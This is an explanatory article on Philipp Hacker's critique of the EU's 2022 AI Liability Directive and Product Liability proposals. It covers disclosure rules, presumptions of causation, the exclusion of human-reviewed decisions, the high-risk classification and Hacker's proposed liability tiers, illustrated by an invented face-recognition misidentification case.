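# Philipp Hacker's critique of the EU AI Liability Directive and the directive's withdrawal

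## What did the Commission propose in 2022, and what was Hacker responding to?

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation in national courts. The same day, it proposed a revision (the PLD Proposal) of the Product Liability Directive, the EU's 1985 law on defective products. The revision became law, but the AILD did not, and the Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025. Philipp Hacker, who holds the chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the European University Viadrina, published a long critique of both proposals within two months of their release and called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" in the subtitle.

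### Why a claim about AI is hard to win

Fault-based liability is the ordinary rule for accidents and other harms between strangers. The claimant has to prove that the defendant intentionally or negligently breached a duty of care and that the breach caused damage. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless, as the keeper of a car does in some European countries. Product liability depends on the product rather than the maker's conduct. The claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm.

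In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), Hacker uses an invented case to show how AI makes these requirements harder to meet. A woman robs a bank, and the bank runs the camera footage through face recognition software from a company called SmartView. The software wrongly identifies one of the bank's customers, Ms Smith, as the robber, and its output automatically freezes her assets. She misses payments, loses her home and runs up penalties before anyone notices the mistake. Only 25% of the pictures in the training data showed women. SmartView and the bank knew this, but Ms Smith doesn't, and she can't find out without access to the data. Even if she could, she would have to show that the skewed data caused this particular mistake, which is hard because a system trained on balanced data also gets some faces wrong.

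The Commission described the problem in much the same way. The recitals (the numbered reasons that open an EU law) of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) describe AI as opaque, complex and partly autonomous, so that proof may be "excessively difficult, if not impossible". A victim may not know whom to sue because so many people are involved in building and running a high-risk system. High up-front costs and long proceedings could also deter people from suing.

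There was also a business argument for the directive. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most commonly named one. The Commission expected national courts to improvise case by case, and it noted that the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned work on liability. A company selling across the EU might then face 27 different sets of rules.

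### What the Parliament had asked for

Two years earlier, in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament had asked for tougher rules. It wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each country must write into its own law. The rules would cover operators, meaning those who control the risk of running an AI system, much as a car owner controls the risk of a car. Operators of high-risk systems on a closed list would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. For all other AI, liability would still depend on fault, but courts would presume the operator at fault unless it proved that it had met its duty of care. Claims against producers would stay under product liability law. The Parliament adopted the text by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its own summary of the document.

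The Commission's impact assessment compared three options: easing the burden of proof; easing it and adding strict liability with compulsory insurance for certain risky uses of AI; or easing it now and reconsidering strict liability in a later review. The Commission chose the third. The review was to take place within five years of the deadline for national laws, which was set at two years after the directive's entry into force.

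The European Commission gave two reasons for waiting to propose strict liability. Legal traditions differ between countries, and the AI products that might justify strict liability because they could endanger the life, health or property of the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market". The second reason would weaken as such products spread. In the public consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions had strongly supported strict liability with insurance, while most business respondents thought it disproportionate.

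Hacker judged the 2022 package "comparatively modest in reach and ambition" next to the Parliament's plan. He was clearly right about strict liability and the burden of proof, but the Commission's two proposals also covered the companies that build AI, while the Parliament's rules were for operators.

### Two proposals side by side

A comparison by Hacker sets out the main differences, given here with small additions from the two proposals.

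| | AILD | PLD Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | National law | EU law |
| What the EU rules govern | Evidence and burden of proof | Conditions of liability as well as proof |
| Scope | AI systems only | Physical products and software, including AI |
| Trigger | Fault | Defectiveness ("supposedly strict" liability, in Hacker's phrase) |
| Possible defendants | Manufacturers, professional users, consumers | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain |
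| Damage | Whatever national law compensates, potentially including violations of fundamental rights and pure economic loss | Death, personal injury, property damage, loss of data |
| Harmonisation | Minimum | Full |

Most of the other rows follow from the first. The PLD Proposal gave claimants a right to compensation, while the AILD only changed how they could prove a claim under national law. Under the AILD, Ms Smith would still rely on, say, French or German tort law, which would define fault and determine which losses she could recover.

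The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) covered material losses from death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data. Only natural persons could claim. AI often causes harms that fit this list badly, such as eviction, late-payment penalties, or the loss of a job that a recruitment system wrongly denied someone. These are pure economic losses, meaning financial harm that does not follow from an injury or damage to property, and the AI Liability Directive could help only where national law compensates them.

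The two proposals also differ in whom Ms Smith could sue. Under the PLD Proposal, she could sue SmartView. If SmartView were based outside the EU, she could sue its importer or authorised representative or, if it had neither, the company that stores and dispatches its products. If none of these companies could be identified, a distributor would be liable unless it named one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The bank only used the software, so the PLD Proposal did not cover it, but the AILD could.

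The AILD proposed minimum harmonisation, so member states could have kept or adopted rules more favourable to claimants. Some already presume that the driver in a road accident was at fault, and they could have kept that rule. The PLD Proposal used full harmonisation, which barred member states from having stricter or more lenient rules within its field.

The PLD Proposal also made it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court could order disclosure of evidence about any product once the claimant had shown that the claim was plausible. It would presume a defect if the defendant withheld that evidence, if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the claimant only had to show that the product contributed to the damage and that it was likely defective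 or its defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer could rebut each of these presumptions.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gave two examples of people the AILD would help: someone harmed because a delivery-drone operator ignored the instructions for use, and someone harmed because a provider broke the rules for AI recruitment services. In each case, the victim could ask a court for information about a high-risk AI system. Ms Smith's case, in which Hacker treats the face recognition software as high-risk, shows this process from the start.

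She first asks SmartView for relevant evidence, such as logs or training data records. SmartView can refuse without legal consequence, but Article 3 then lets her ask a court to order disclosure, even before she files a claim for damages. She must present facts and evidence that make such a claim plausible. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must weigh trade secrets, which it can protect by limiting who sees the documents. The procedure covers only high-risk systems because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires detailed records only for those, and the Commission did not want to impose the same paperwork on everyone else.

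(Hacker reads Article 3 as available in strict liability claims too. The text points the other way: Article 1 ties disclosure to fault-based claims, and Article 2 defines a "claim for damages" as a fault-based one.)

If the case is now in court and SmartView defies a judge's order to disclose evidence, Article 3(5) requires the court to presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. SmartView can rebut this presumption with other evidence. As the article is worded, the presumption applies only to a defendant in a claim for damages, so a company that defied an order before any lawsuit would escape it.

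That leaves causation. Article 4 would have made the court presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system produced, or failed to produce, on three conditions:

1. The claimant proves the defendant's fault, or the court presumes it under Article 3(5). The fault must consist in breaking a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the AI system's output or its failure to produce one.
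3. The claimant proves that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The European Commission illustrated the second condition with a system running outside its permitted area. If the damage happens outside that area, the breach has probably influenced the output, whereas a failure to register the system with an authority has not.

For high-risk systems, the first condition was narrower. A claimant suing the provider had to show that it had breached one of five sets of AI Act duties: on the quality of training data, on transparency, on design for human oversight, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or on correcting and recalling a faulty system. A claimant suing a user had to show that the user had failed to follow the instructions for use, failed to monitor the system, or fed it irrelevant data. The court would not apply the presumption if the defendant showed that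 the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove causation.

For AI outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. A consumer might face it after materially interfering with how a product operated, but not for using the product as intended.

Ms Smith obtains the training records, which show the shortage of women. She argues that SmartView breached the AI Act's data rules and that the imbalance probably affected the match. If the court agrees, SmartView has to show that its breach could not have caused the error, for instance because a balanced data set would have produced the same match.

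The directive would have spared her from proving only one of the several things her claim required. She would still have to prove the breach, unless SmartView defied the court, and Hacker points out that she would need to pay AI experts to do it. She would also have to prove that the match led to the freeze, and what the freeze cost her. The AILD would have applied only if the freeze was automatic, not if a bank employee had looked at the match and then decided to block the accounts. The Commission excluded such cases because it thought causation was no harder to prove when a person acts on an AI system's advice, but Hacker disagreed.

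### The tie to the AI Act, and the drafts Hacker read

When Hacker wrote, the AI Act was still a proposal, published by the Commission in April 2021. It set safety duties for high-risk systems and relied on public authorities to check compliance and punish breaches. The Commission acknowledged in the AILD's recitals that the Act offered no compensation to people harmed by AI and gave them no right to see the records it required companies to keep. Hacker wrote more broadly that the Act gave affected people no individual rights, while the liability proposals had no specific rules on how to develop or deploy AI. The AILD linked the two by letting a victim use a breach of the Act as the fault in a lawsuit.

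The AILD also used the AI Act's definitions of an AI system, a high-risk system, a provider and a user. Any change negotiators made to those definitions would therefore change who could use the AILD, and against whom.

Hacker revised the article as those negotiations proceeded. Hacker (2022) posted the first version of *The European AI Liability Directives* on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had posted four revisions by 23 January 2023. In March, Hacker wrote in a short summary of the article for the Oxford law faculty's blog that the AILD had stalled while the PLD Proposal was advancing through the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The sixth version, of 28 July 2023, discusses ChatGPT and similar models at length and covers the position on the AI Act that the Parliament had adopted that June. *Computer Law & Security Review* published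 the article in November 2023.

Unless he notes otherwise, Hacker cites the Council's late 2022 version of the AI Act, though some passages use the Parliament's 2023 version. Article numbers and wording changed afterwards, so his references may not match current law. For example, the duties of professional users are in Article 29 of the drafts but Article 26 of the final Act, which calls these users "deployers". Commission staff also had to revise their text to fit the finished Act, and the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) is the updated version. Hacker's references to the PLD Proposal follow the 2022 draft, not the directive as adopted.

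## Why did Hacker call the proposals half-hearted?

Hacker thought the Commission was moving in the right direction. He welcomed the disclosure orders and the presumptions, but found them too narrow, and in places too badly drafted, to do what the Commission wanted. These problems appear when Ms Smith, the bank customer whom SmartView's software misidentified as a robber, uses the AILD to sue first the developer and then the bank.

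### Suing the developer

The claim against SmartView is the easier one. Once Ms Smith has proved that using too few pictures of women broke the AI Act's data rules, SmartView has to prove that the breach did not cause the wrong match.

SmartView might reply that software trained on equal numbers of men and women could also have picked her out by mistake. Hacker argues that courts should reject this defence. Every machine learning model makes some mistakes, so if the mere possibility of the same mistake were enough to defeat the presumption, it would never help anyone. SmartView might also invoke the exception for claimants who can reasonably get the evidence and expertise themselves. Hacker thinks this exception does not cover an expert she would have to hire, since the recitals mention logs and documentation and aim to spare claimants needless expense, but he cannot rule it out.

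Ms Smith's main expense comes earlier, when she has to prove the breach. Even an expert has to examine a lot of the training data to tell whether they are representative and complete, so she must pay before she knows whether there is anything to find. A data set with only 25% women is easy to criticise, but a subtler flaw could take weeks of paid work to find or rule out.

She could skip this step if SmartView defied a disclosure order, but few companies would do that. Writing about the corresponding rule in the PLD Proposal, Hacker predicted that defendants would usually comply in some form and overwhelm claimants with inconclusive data, and SmartView would have the same incentive to do so.

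Even a presumed breach might not be enough for Ms Smith to win damages. Li and Schütte pointed out in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2024) that fault in some member states requires something beyond a breach of duty, such as personal culpability. The AILD treated the breach as fault only to presume causation, so she would still have to prove fault as her own country defines it.

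The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, noted that claimants could still rely on a reversed burden of proof in countries that have one. Elsewhere, the directive would mostly have replaced one difficulty for Ms Smith with another. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023) argue in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* that her burden would shift from proving fault to obtaining and understanding the evidence. Wachter (2024), a scholar of technology regulation at Oxford, calls the claimant's job a "herculean task", citing Hacker.

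### Suing the bank

The bank let the software freeze Ms Smith's accounts without anyone checking the match. Under the draft AI Act, professional users had to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Hacker assumes that SmartView's instructions called for such oversight, as most providers' instructions probably would, if only to shift some of the liability to their customers. So the bank breached its duty, and Ms Smith can prove this without a data expert. Article 4 of the liability directive then requires the court to presume that the breach influenced the software's output.

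Article 4 is badly drafted here because it assumes that the fault comes first, then the output, then the damage. But oversight takes place after the software has named someone. If a bank employee had compared Ms Smith's face with the footage, the software would still have named her, but the employee would have stopped the freeze. The bank can therefore rebut the presumption simply by pointing out that the output would have been the same with oversight.

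Ms Smith needs a presumption that the missing oversight caused the damage, but Article 4 does not contain one. She has to prove that a competent reviewer would have caught the mistake, which is difficult when, as Hacker notes, there are no settled standards for proper oversight. The same gap in Article 4 affects the provider's duties to design a system that people can oversee and to make it transparent, at least where the explanation comes after the output.

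Hacker considers whether earlier oversight could close the gap. It might have revealed that the software performed badly on women, and someone might have corrected it before the robbery, but he finds this far-fetched. Li and Schütte, by contrast, count a hospital's failure to supervise an AI diagnostic tool among the faults that can affect an output, because users are responsible for keeping a system updated and fit for its job. Their view makes sense for a hospital that runs the tool every day, since checking last month's results could improve next month's. But it does little to help Ms Smith if the bank runs a search only after a robbery.

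Hacker does read Article 4 generously when the defendant is a consumer. If someone sends a self-driving car out in weather it can't handle, the car may behave exactly as programmed, but without that person's mistake it would not have been driving there and would not have produced the harmful output. This reasoning doesn't help against the bank, because a bank with proper oversight would still have run the software.

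### When a person makes the final decision

If an employee did look at the match, believed it and froze the accounts, Recital 15 puts the case outside the directive.

Li and Schütte show how narrow the distinction is with the example of a patient harmed after an AI diagnosis. The patient could use the AILD against a doctor who received bad advice because they operated the tool wrongly, but not against one who operated it correctly and made a wrong assessment based on its advice.

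Hacker wanted the exclusion for human-reviewed decisions deleted. Many important decisions already pass through human review, especially when the system has low confidence in its output. Companies could avoid the directive by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the machine suggests. Even honest reviewers may trust the machine too much, although researchers disagree about how strong this automation bias is. EU data protection law gives people a right to ask for human intervention in some automated decisions, so a victim who used that right could lose the directive's help. The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a bank that obeyed it would often fall outside the directive.

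He also rejected the Commission's view that proof is no harder in these cases. Ms Smith would have to show that the employee should have distrusted the software, which means showing what a careful person would have noticed about a complex technical system.

Wachter agrees that a token "human in the loop" would let companies avoid liability. Courts might have closed this loophole. Under data protection law, regulators and some courts have treated a decision as automated unless the human involvement was substantial, and judges could have read Recital 15 the same way. But that would not help a victim if a person had really reviewed the case and reached the wrong answer. Together, Recital 15 and the flaw in Article 4 leave Ms Smith with little against the bank, because the bank can rebut the presumption if nobody reviewed the match, and the directive doesn't apply if somebody did.

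### Getting and reading the evidence

Ms Smith can meet the plausibility test for a disclosure order, because the software plainly named the wrong person. The test is harder to meet for someone rejected by a recruitment system, since a rejection alone does not suggest an error. Hacker compares this test with EU anti-discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, though claimants often cannot present even those facts.

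Ziosi and colleagues add that the directive did not define "plausible", which leaves courts some flexibility but may discourage people without legal training. Many victims would not complain at all because they would not know they had been harmed. A woman may not know, for example, that an algorithm is showing men better job advertisements. Li and Schütte consider the process circular, because claimants have to show that an AI system caused their harm before they can get the evidence that might show it.

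The final AI Act helps a little. Wachter notes that it gives individuals a right to complain to a supervisory authority and a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, neither of which was in the Commission's original draft. An explanation could supply the first facts for a claim, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a decision was made.

Claimants who did get documents might not understand them, because the AI Act's documentation is meant for engineers, consultants and regulators rather than consumers, their lawyers and judges. Hacker wanted companies to provide information that a lawyer experienced in technology cases could follow. He also noticed that disclosure covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that had illegally failed to keep records might say it had nothing to disclose.

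The evidence may also be held by someone other than the defendant. A patient suing a hospital may need logs from the maker of the diagnostic tool, and Li and Schütte point out that the directive's presumption would not apply to a third party that refused to produce them.

Hacker's biggest complaint was that disclosure covered only high-risk systems. He thought it futile to spare other companies the paperwork when developers could face disclosure orders under the PLD Proposal anyway. That argument works for developers like SmartView, but not for users like the bank, which the PLD Proposal didn't cover. Li and Schütte come closer to the Commission's view. If member states extended disclosure to other systems, providers would start keeping logs in case of a lawsuit, which would defeat much of the purpose of the AI Act's lighter treatment of them.

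Some limits are justified, and Hacker accepts that companies need protection from vexatious suits and from rivals who sue to learn their trade secrets. Pretrial discovery in the United States has had both problems, and courts there can issue protective orders that restrict who sees a secret or excuse a party from revealing it. Ziosi and colleagues also acknowledge that the AILD's conditions would prevent a flood of claims. But the two problems need different remedies. Ms Smith has no commercial use for SmartView's training data, so the danger to trade secrets is a weak reason for making her meet the same threshold as a competitor.

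### Borrowing the AI Act's idea of high risk

Hacker questioned whether liability law should take the high-risk label from the AI Act at all, because so much depended on it. The Act gives regulators a way to decide which kinds of AI need close control for the sake of society, while a court hearing a damages claim deals with one injured person.

Hacker imagines a society of one million people in which an AI application threatens serious damage to just five. He gives no amounts, but if each of the five lost €100,000, the total would be €500,000, or 50 cents per inhabitant. A regulator might reasonably have more urgent things to do, even though the loss could be ruinous for the five. The expected harm to society is low, but it is distributed extremely unevenly. Using one list for both regulation and liability would leave those five people without the disclosure procedure and with a harder route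 to the presumption of causation.

The reasoning is sound, but the three examples that Hacker gives of systems missing from the list don't illustrate it very well. All three could affect large numbers of people. They are better evidence for a simpler complaint, that the drafts left out systems capable of serious harm. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, dealt with only one of them fully:

| System | Hacker's concern | The drafts he discussed | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
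|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Death and injury | High-risk in name, but exempt from the core duties | Essentially unchanged; vehicle safety law governs them |
| Emotion recognition | Intrusion into private life | Not high-risk in the Council's text; the Parliament added it | High-risk, and banned at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons |
| Insurance pricing | Large financial losses | High-risk only for life and health insurance | The same |

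The AI Act's core duties did not apply to self-driving cars, so Hacker concluded that the parts of the directive's Articles 3 and 4 that relied on those duties would not work for them either. Lawmakers had left these cars to separate vehicle legislation rather than judging them harmless. That division makes sense for safety inspections, but it is a poor reason to deny evidence to someone a car has injured.

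Wachter sees a further problem with systems outside the high-risk list. A claimant must show a breach of duty to prove fault, but the AI Act sets very few duties for these systems. The claimant would have to find one in other legislation or in national law.

The borrowed list could also be too broad. Under the Council's 2022 text, providers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would have faced nearly all the high-risk duties if anyone might use their systems for a high-risk purpose. Hacker objected that this covered almost every such system, including many open-source ones, and would also subject them to the tougher liability rules. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but Wachter found it unclear whether the AILD would have treated them as high-risk.

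Hacker had a similar objection to the Act's definition of AI. It might include linear regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method, yet leave out conventional software with thousands of variables that is just as hard to understand as AI. Some companies also advertise ordinary software as AI, so a victim could easily sue under the wrong directive.

### Is product liability really strict?

The Commission justified having two directives partly by a difference in principle. Product liability was strict, so it had its own rules, while the AILD helped with national claims based on fault. Hacker calls this contrast a fiction, at least in most AI cases.

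Lawyers distinguish three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item worse than its design, as when an interrupted download leaves part of an AI model missing from a single device. Liability for these defects is truly strict, because the manufacturer pays however careful it was. A warning defect is a mistake or gap in the instructions. A design defect affects every copy, and most AI errors are design defects. For example, if a face recognition model does badly with people above a certain age, it does badly on every device that runs it.

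An error alone does not prove a design defect. Hacker discusses a fatal crash in May 2016 in which, by his account, a Tesla on Autopilot mistook a truck crossing the road for a distant bridge. No driver in a normal state would do that. But if the system reduced accidents by 90% compared with human drivers, and removing this rare error was possible but costly, the car would be defective only if the manufacturer should have chosen another design, given the cost and the danger. Germany's highest civil court used this kind of test in a 2009 case about airbags.

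Asking whether a company should have designed its product differently is very close to asking whether it broke a duty of care, so the test for defectiveness reintroduces fault. In Ms Smith's case, the same skewed training data would count as SmartView's fault in one lawsuit and as a defect in the other.

Wachter also denies that the revised product liability rules are strict, though her main reason is that claimants have to prove both the defect and its link to the damage. Li and Schütte still call the rules strict, but they too observe that proving a defect can be much harder than satisfying a fault-based rule. Hacker is talking about an objective breach of duty. Some countries also require personal culpability, and there a product claim would still spare the victim from proving it. "Fiction" is therefore a little strong as a description of the law, but it fairly describes the evidence a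 victim would need.

If both kinds of claim depend on much the same evidence, claimants need much the same help, but the two proposals helped them differently. For example, the PLD Proposal let courts presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctioned, while the AILD had no such presumption for a breach of duty. Hacker concluded that one set of rules should cover both kinds of claim.

### Why the Commission held back

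Differences between national laws complicate that conclusion. According to Li and Schütte, the Commission chose to proceed in stages because it considered this proportionate, effective and politically feasible. Member states disagree about what fault, damage and causation mean, and about which activities are dangerous enough for strict liability. Academics had drafted common European principles of tort law years earlier, but governments never adopted them. Agreeing on shared rules just for AI could be even harder, and Li and Schütte doubt that differences between national laws alone justify trying.

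Hacker acknowledged that a single regulation was politically unlikely because most member states cherish their own liability rules. But the Commission could have addressed some of his objections without asking any country to change its definition of fault. For example, it could have extended Article 4's presumption to the damage or removed the exclusion in Recital 15.

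## What did Hacker want instead?

Hacker wanted a single EU regulation on liability for AI and other software, with the same rules in every member state. He did not expect governments to accept it in that round of lawmaking, so he also proposed amendments to the two directives. His article ends with 51 recommendations covering both the regulation and the amendments.

### One law instead of two

Hacker's main precedent was data protection. The EU first regulated it with a directive, which each country implemented differently. Those differences were a key reason the EU replaced the directive with a regulation, the GDPR. Hacker expected AI liability rules to fragment too, especially since the AILD set only minimum requirements. That would make it hard for small companies to sell across the EU and for victims to work out which rules applied to a provider in another country.

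Hacker's plan would apply the same disclosure rules and presumptions to claims under national and EU law. A victim could also use the AI rules against any company that publicly said it used AI, even if its product turned out to be ordinary software.

Several of the smaller changes Hacker proposed would have helped Ms Smith. A court could order disclosure once she showed that she had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. Only competitors would have to show that their claim was plausible. The court would presume that the bank's lack of oversight caused her damage, which would close the gap in Article 4. He also wanted better access to litigation funding for people who can't afford AI experts.

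### Who would pay, and on what terms

The most ambitious part of the plan is a set of liability tiers. The top tier is what Hacker calls "truly strict" liability, under which the claimant must prove only that the system caused the damage. This would be the general rule for companies that develop high-risk AI or use it professionally. His list of high-risk systems is longer than the AI Act's, since it includes self-driving cars and all insurance pricing.

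| System or defendant | What the claimant would have to prove | How the defendant could avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI that should cause no harm, such as self-driving cars and medical AI | The system caused the damage | Force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event |
| AI that the AI Act bans | The same, even against consumers | The same |
| High-risk AI that unavoidably disadvantages some people, such as credit scoring | Damage; the court presumes a defect or fault, and that this caused the damage | Show that the system worked properly, or that the defect or fault did not cause the damage |
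| Small and medium-sized firms in a product's first three years, and AI that is not high-risk | Much the same, though Hacker refers here to the Commission's presumptions, which had conditions attached | The same |
| Consumers who use AI | Fault; the court presumes causation only in limited cases | Rebut the presumption, where it applies |

In every tier, the defendant could also argue that the victim had been careless.

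The case for strict liability comes largely from the economics of accidents. Under a fault rule, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when it decides how many cars to put on the road. Under strict liability, each extra car adds to the damages it can expect to pay. Courts also avoid a slow and error-prone inquiry into whether an engineer should have acted differently. Hacker also thought it fair that those who profit from a product should bear its costs.

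Even under strict liability, some victims would find causation hard to prove. Someone hit by a self-driving car can usually show what caused their injuries, but a patient has to show that the software's advice, rather than the illness, made them worse. That may be the hardest part of the patient's case. Read literally, the plan could make causation harder to prove for this patient than for someone suing a small firm, because only the lower tier includes a presumption of causation.

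Caps on damages would keep the top tier insurable, and smaller firms could apply for subsidies towards their premiums. Those firms would also get three years in the lower tier, even for high-risk products. Hacker describes this as a subsidy for AI development, but victims would pay part of it. A pedestrian hit by a start-up's car would have a weaker claim than one hit by a large manufacturer's, even if their injuries were equally bad. Subsidised insurance seems the better measure, because it supports small firms without weakening victims' claims.

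Consumers would stay under ordinary fault rules because they usually know no more about the technology than the people they injure. Their mistakes also tend to be practical ones that a court can judge without an AI expert.

### AI that is supposed to disadvantage people

The third row of the table depends on a distinction Hacker introduced between illegitimate-harm models, which should cause no harm when they work properly, and legitimate-harm models, which rank or reject people and so disadvantage some of them even when they work perfectly. If a lender were strictly liable for its credit scoring, it would owe damages to every applicant it rightly turned down.

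Hacker therefore let the operator defend itself. If a rejected job applicant suspected discrimination and sued, the court would presume that the recruitment system had discriminated unlawfully. The employer could rebut this with information about the training data, the system's general fairness and the applicant's own case. Hacker says this adds no burden, because the AI Act and data protection law already require companies to provide such information. Providing the information adds no burden, but an employer that rejects 500 people could still have to defend itself against any of them.

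He also suggested a rough numerical test. A system belongs in the legitimate-harm group if a considerable share of its outputs in a given use, perhaps more than 20%, cause damage that even perfect predictions could not have avoided. (The article attaches this figure to illegitimate-harm models, but the rest of the passage makes sense only the other way round.)

Medical triage software, which decides the order in which an emergency department treats its patients, is hard to classify. Hacker puts medical AI in the illegitimate-harm group, which makes sense for a diagnostic tool because a correct diagnosis does not injure the patient. But triage software ranks people, as a recruitment system does. Suppose 100 patients arrive in one night. A perfect ranking gets everyone treated in time if there are enough doctors, but if there are too few, 25 patients might get worse while they wait, whatever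 order the software chooses. By the 20% test, the same software is an illegitimate-harm model on a night with enough doctors and a legitimate-harm model on a night with too few. A court could look at a whole year instead of a night, but the developer's liability would still depend on how many doctors the hospital employs.

A more useful question would be whether the software put this patient in the wrong place in the queue. If it mistook a heart attack for indigestion, the patient has much the same complaint as someone who was misdiagnosed. If it ranked everyone correctly, strict liability would make the developer pay for harm caused by the hospital's shortage of doctors.

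Ms Smith has a similar problem. Hacker counts some face recognition as legitimate-harm AI, since a correct match can lead to a justified arrest. She would therefore get only the presumptions, and SmartView could try to show that its software was sound and had made an unavoidable mistake. Yet a perfect system would never have harmed her, so the reason for sparing lenders from strict liability doesn't apply to her. Strict liability limited to wrong outputs would help her, but it works only where people can tell that an output was wrong. She can prove she did not rob the bank, but a rejected borrower can't easily prove they would have repaid the loan.

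The plan does more for people like Ms Smith through the kinds of loss it covers. Hacker wanted product liability to include pure economic loss, at least for high-risk AI. He knew that strict liability for financial losses could become excessive, so he would have applied strict liability to pure economic loss only for banned systems and for high-risk illegitimate-harm models that mainly cause financial damage. He expected this rule to affect none of the major high-risk uses in the economy.

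### When is the design of an AI system defective?

Truly strict liability would make this question unnecessary for self-driving cars. The question would still matter in the lower tiers, and for cars too if lawmakers kept the existing form of product liability, which Hacker expected them to do.

Some legal scholars would call the driving system that mistook a truck for a bridge defective simply because an average human driver would not have made that mistake. Hacker objects that whether a human would have made the mistake makes no difference to the injured person, and that the test could keep a system off the road even if it is much safer overall. He would instead judge the system's performance across all the cars that run it.

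Where technical standards exist, they would presumptively determine whether a product is defective. Otherwise, a court would presume a defect if the system performs worse than people do on average. The manufacturer could rebut this by showing that people are safer with the system than without it, that no reasonable alternative design would have avoided the error, and that it warned users about the remaining errors. For example, a cancer detection tool that is worse than a specialist might pass in a region with no specialists. But a hospital that could hire more staff could not use the same tool to save money if the staff would help patients more.

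Under Hacker's proposal, a product that outperforms humans could still be defective, because otherwise manufacturers would have no reason to keep improving it. They would still have to adopt any reasonable alternative design, warn of the remaining errors and show that the product benefits society overall. But a product would not become defective merely because a competitor's was better.

For example, suppose a driving system causes 100 accidents over a distance in which human drivers would have caused 1,000. In two of the 100, the system mistakes a truck for a bridge, causing €4 million in damage. If a different design would have prevented both accidents for €3 million and worked equally well otherwise, the system is defective, even though it is far safer than human drivers. If that design would have cost €40 million, the system is not defective as long as the manufacturer gave a warning,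 and the victims get nothing under product liability. That result is a good argument for the strict liability that Hacker preferred for cars.

Comparing AI with people is much harder in hiring or lending than in driving, where you can count accidents per kilometre. In hiring, nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done in the job.

Some defects are impossible to discover even with the best knowledge available when a product goes on sale, and the PLD Proposal excused manufacturers from liability for them. Hacker accepted that this protects innovation, but he thought it unjust to leave the victims with the loss. He proposed an EU-wide fund to compensate them. The fund would not make companies careless, since they could not have found these defects anyway.

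### Models with a thousand uses

Hacker would apply the high-risk rules only to the high-risk applications of a foundation model, a large model such as GPT-4 that other companies can adapt for many purposes. He imagines a model that supports 1,000 applications, only one of them high-risk. Strict liability for the whole model would expose its developer to costs that it could neither control nor insure against.

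In that application, the victim could claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the company using it. The two companies would agree in advance how to divide their duties under the AI Act, and whichever one paid could recover the money from the one at fault. Hacker's example is a company that uses a foundation model for recruitment, which fits awkwardly because his own scheme puts recruitment in the tier with presumptions rather than strict liability.

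The Future of Life Institute wanted nearly the reverse. It called for strict liability for general-purpose AI, which it argued would encourage providers to innovate safely, and fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk systems. It also wanted the directive to cover open-source AI, even when non-commercial. Hacker wanted to carry over the PLD Proposal's open-source exemption, but not for commercial products that incorporate open-source code.

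They disagree about whether the danger comes from the model or from its use. Hacker's approach works well when the harm arises from a choice by the company deploying the model, such as using a chatbot to screen patients. It works less well when a flaw in the model causes harm across hundreds of ordinary applications. Perhaps none of those applications would count as high-risk, and the developer may be the only company able to fix the flaw. Victims would still benefit from presumptions, but the developer could escape liability by showing it had taken reasonable care.

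### Targets for developers and new grounds for claims

Hacker also wanted developers to know when they had done enough to comply. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, which gives engineers little guidance. Hacker proposed safe harbours, numerical targets that create a presumption of compliance. A recruitment tool might qualify with an accuracy above 80% and an F1 score above 0.8. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Very poor results would create a presumption of non-compliance, with a grey zone in between.

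A single target can hide the kind of problem Ms Smith encountered. A recruitment tool tested on 75 men and 25 women might be right about 70 of the men but only 12 of the women. Its overall accuracy would be 82%, although it would do no better than a coin toss for women. It could also reach the F1 target. Hacker wanted separate rules on which fairness measures apply to which uses, and safe harbours would be risky without them.

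Hacker also wanted the AILD's presumption of causation to cover discrimination claims explicitly. The presumption applied only to claims based on fault, and EU equality law does not require fault, so on a narrow reading it would not have covered discrimination. He thought courts should also be able to treat discriminatory output as a product defect in some cases, which the Commission did not accept.

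Hacker thought a company should bear the consequences of choosing a model nobody can interpret. If it couldn't produce evidence about how the model reached its decisions, the court would presume fault or a defect, just as if the company had withheld that evidence.

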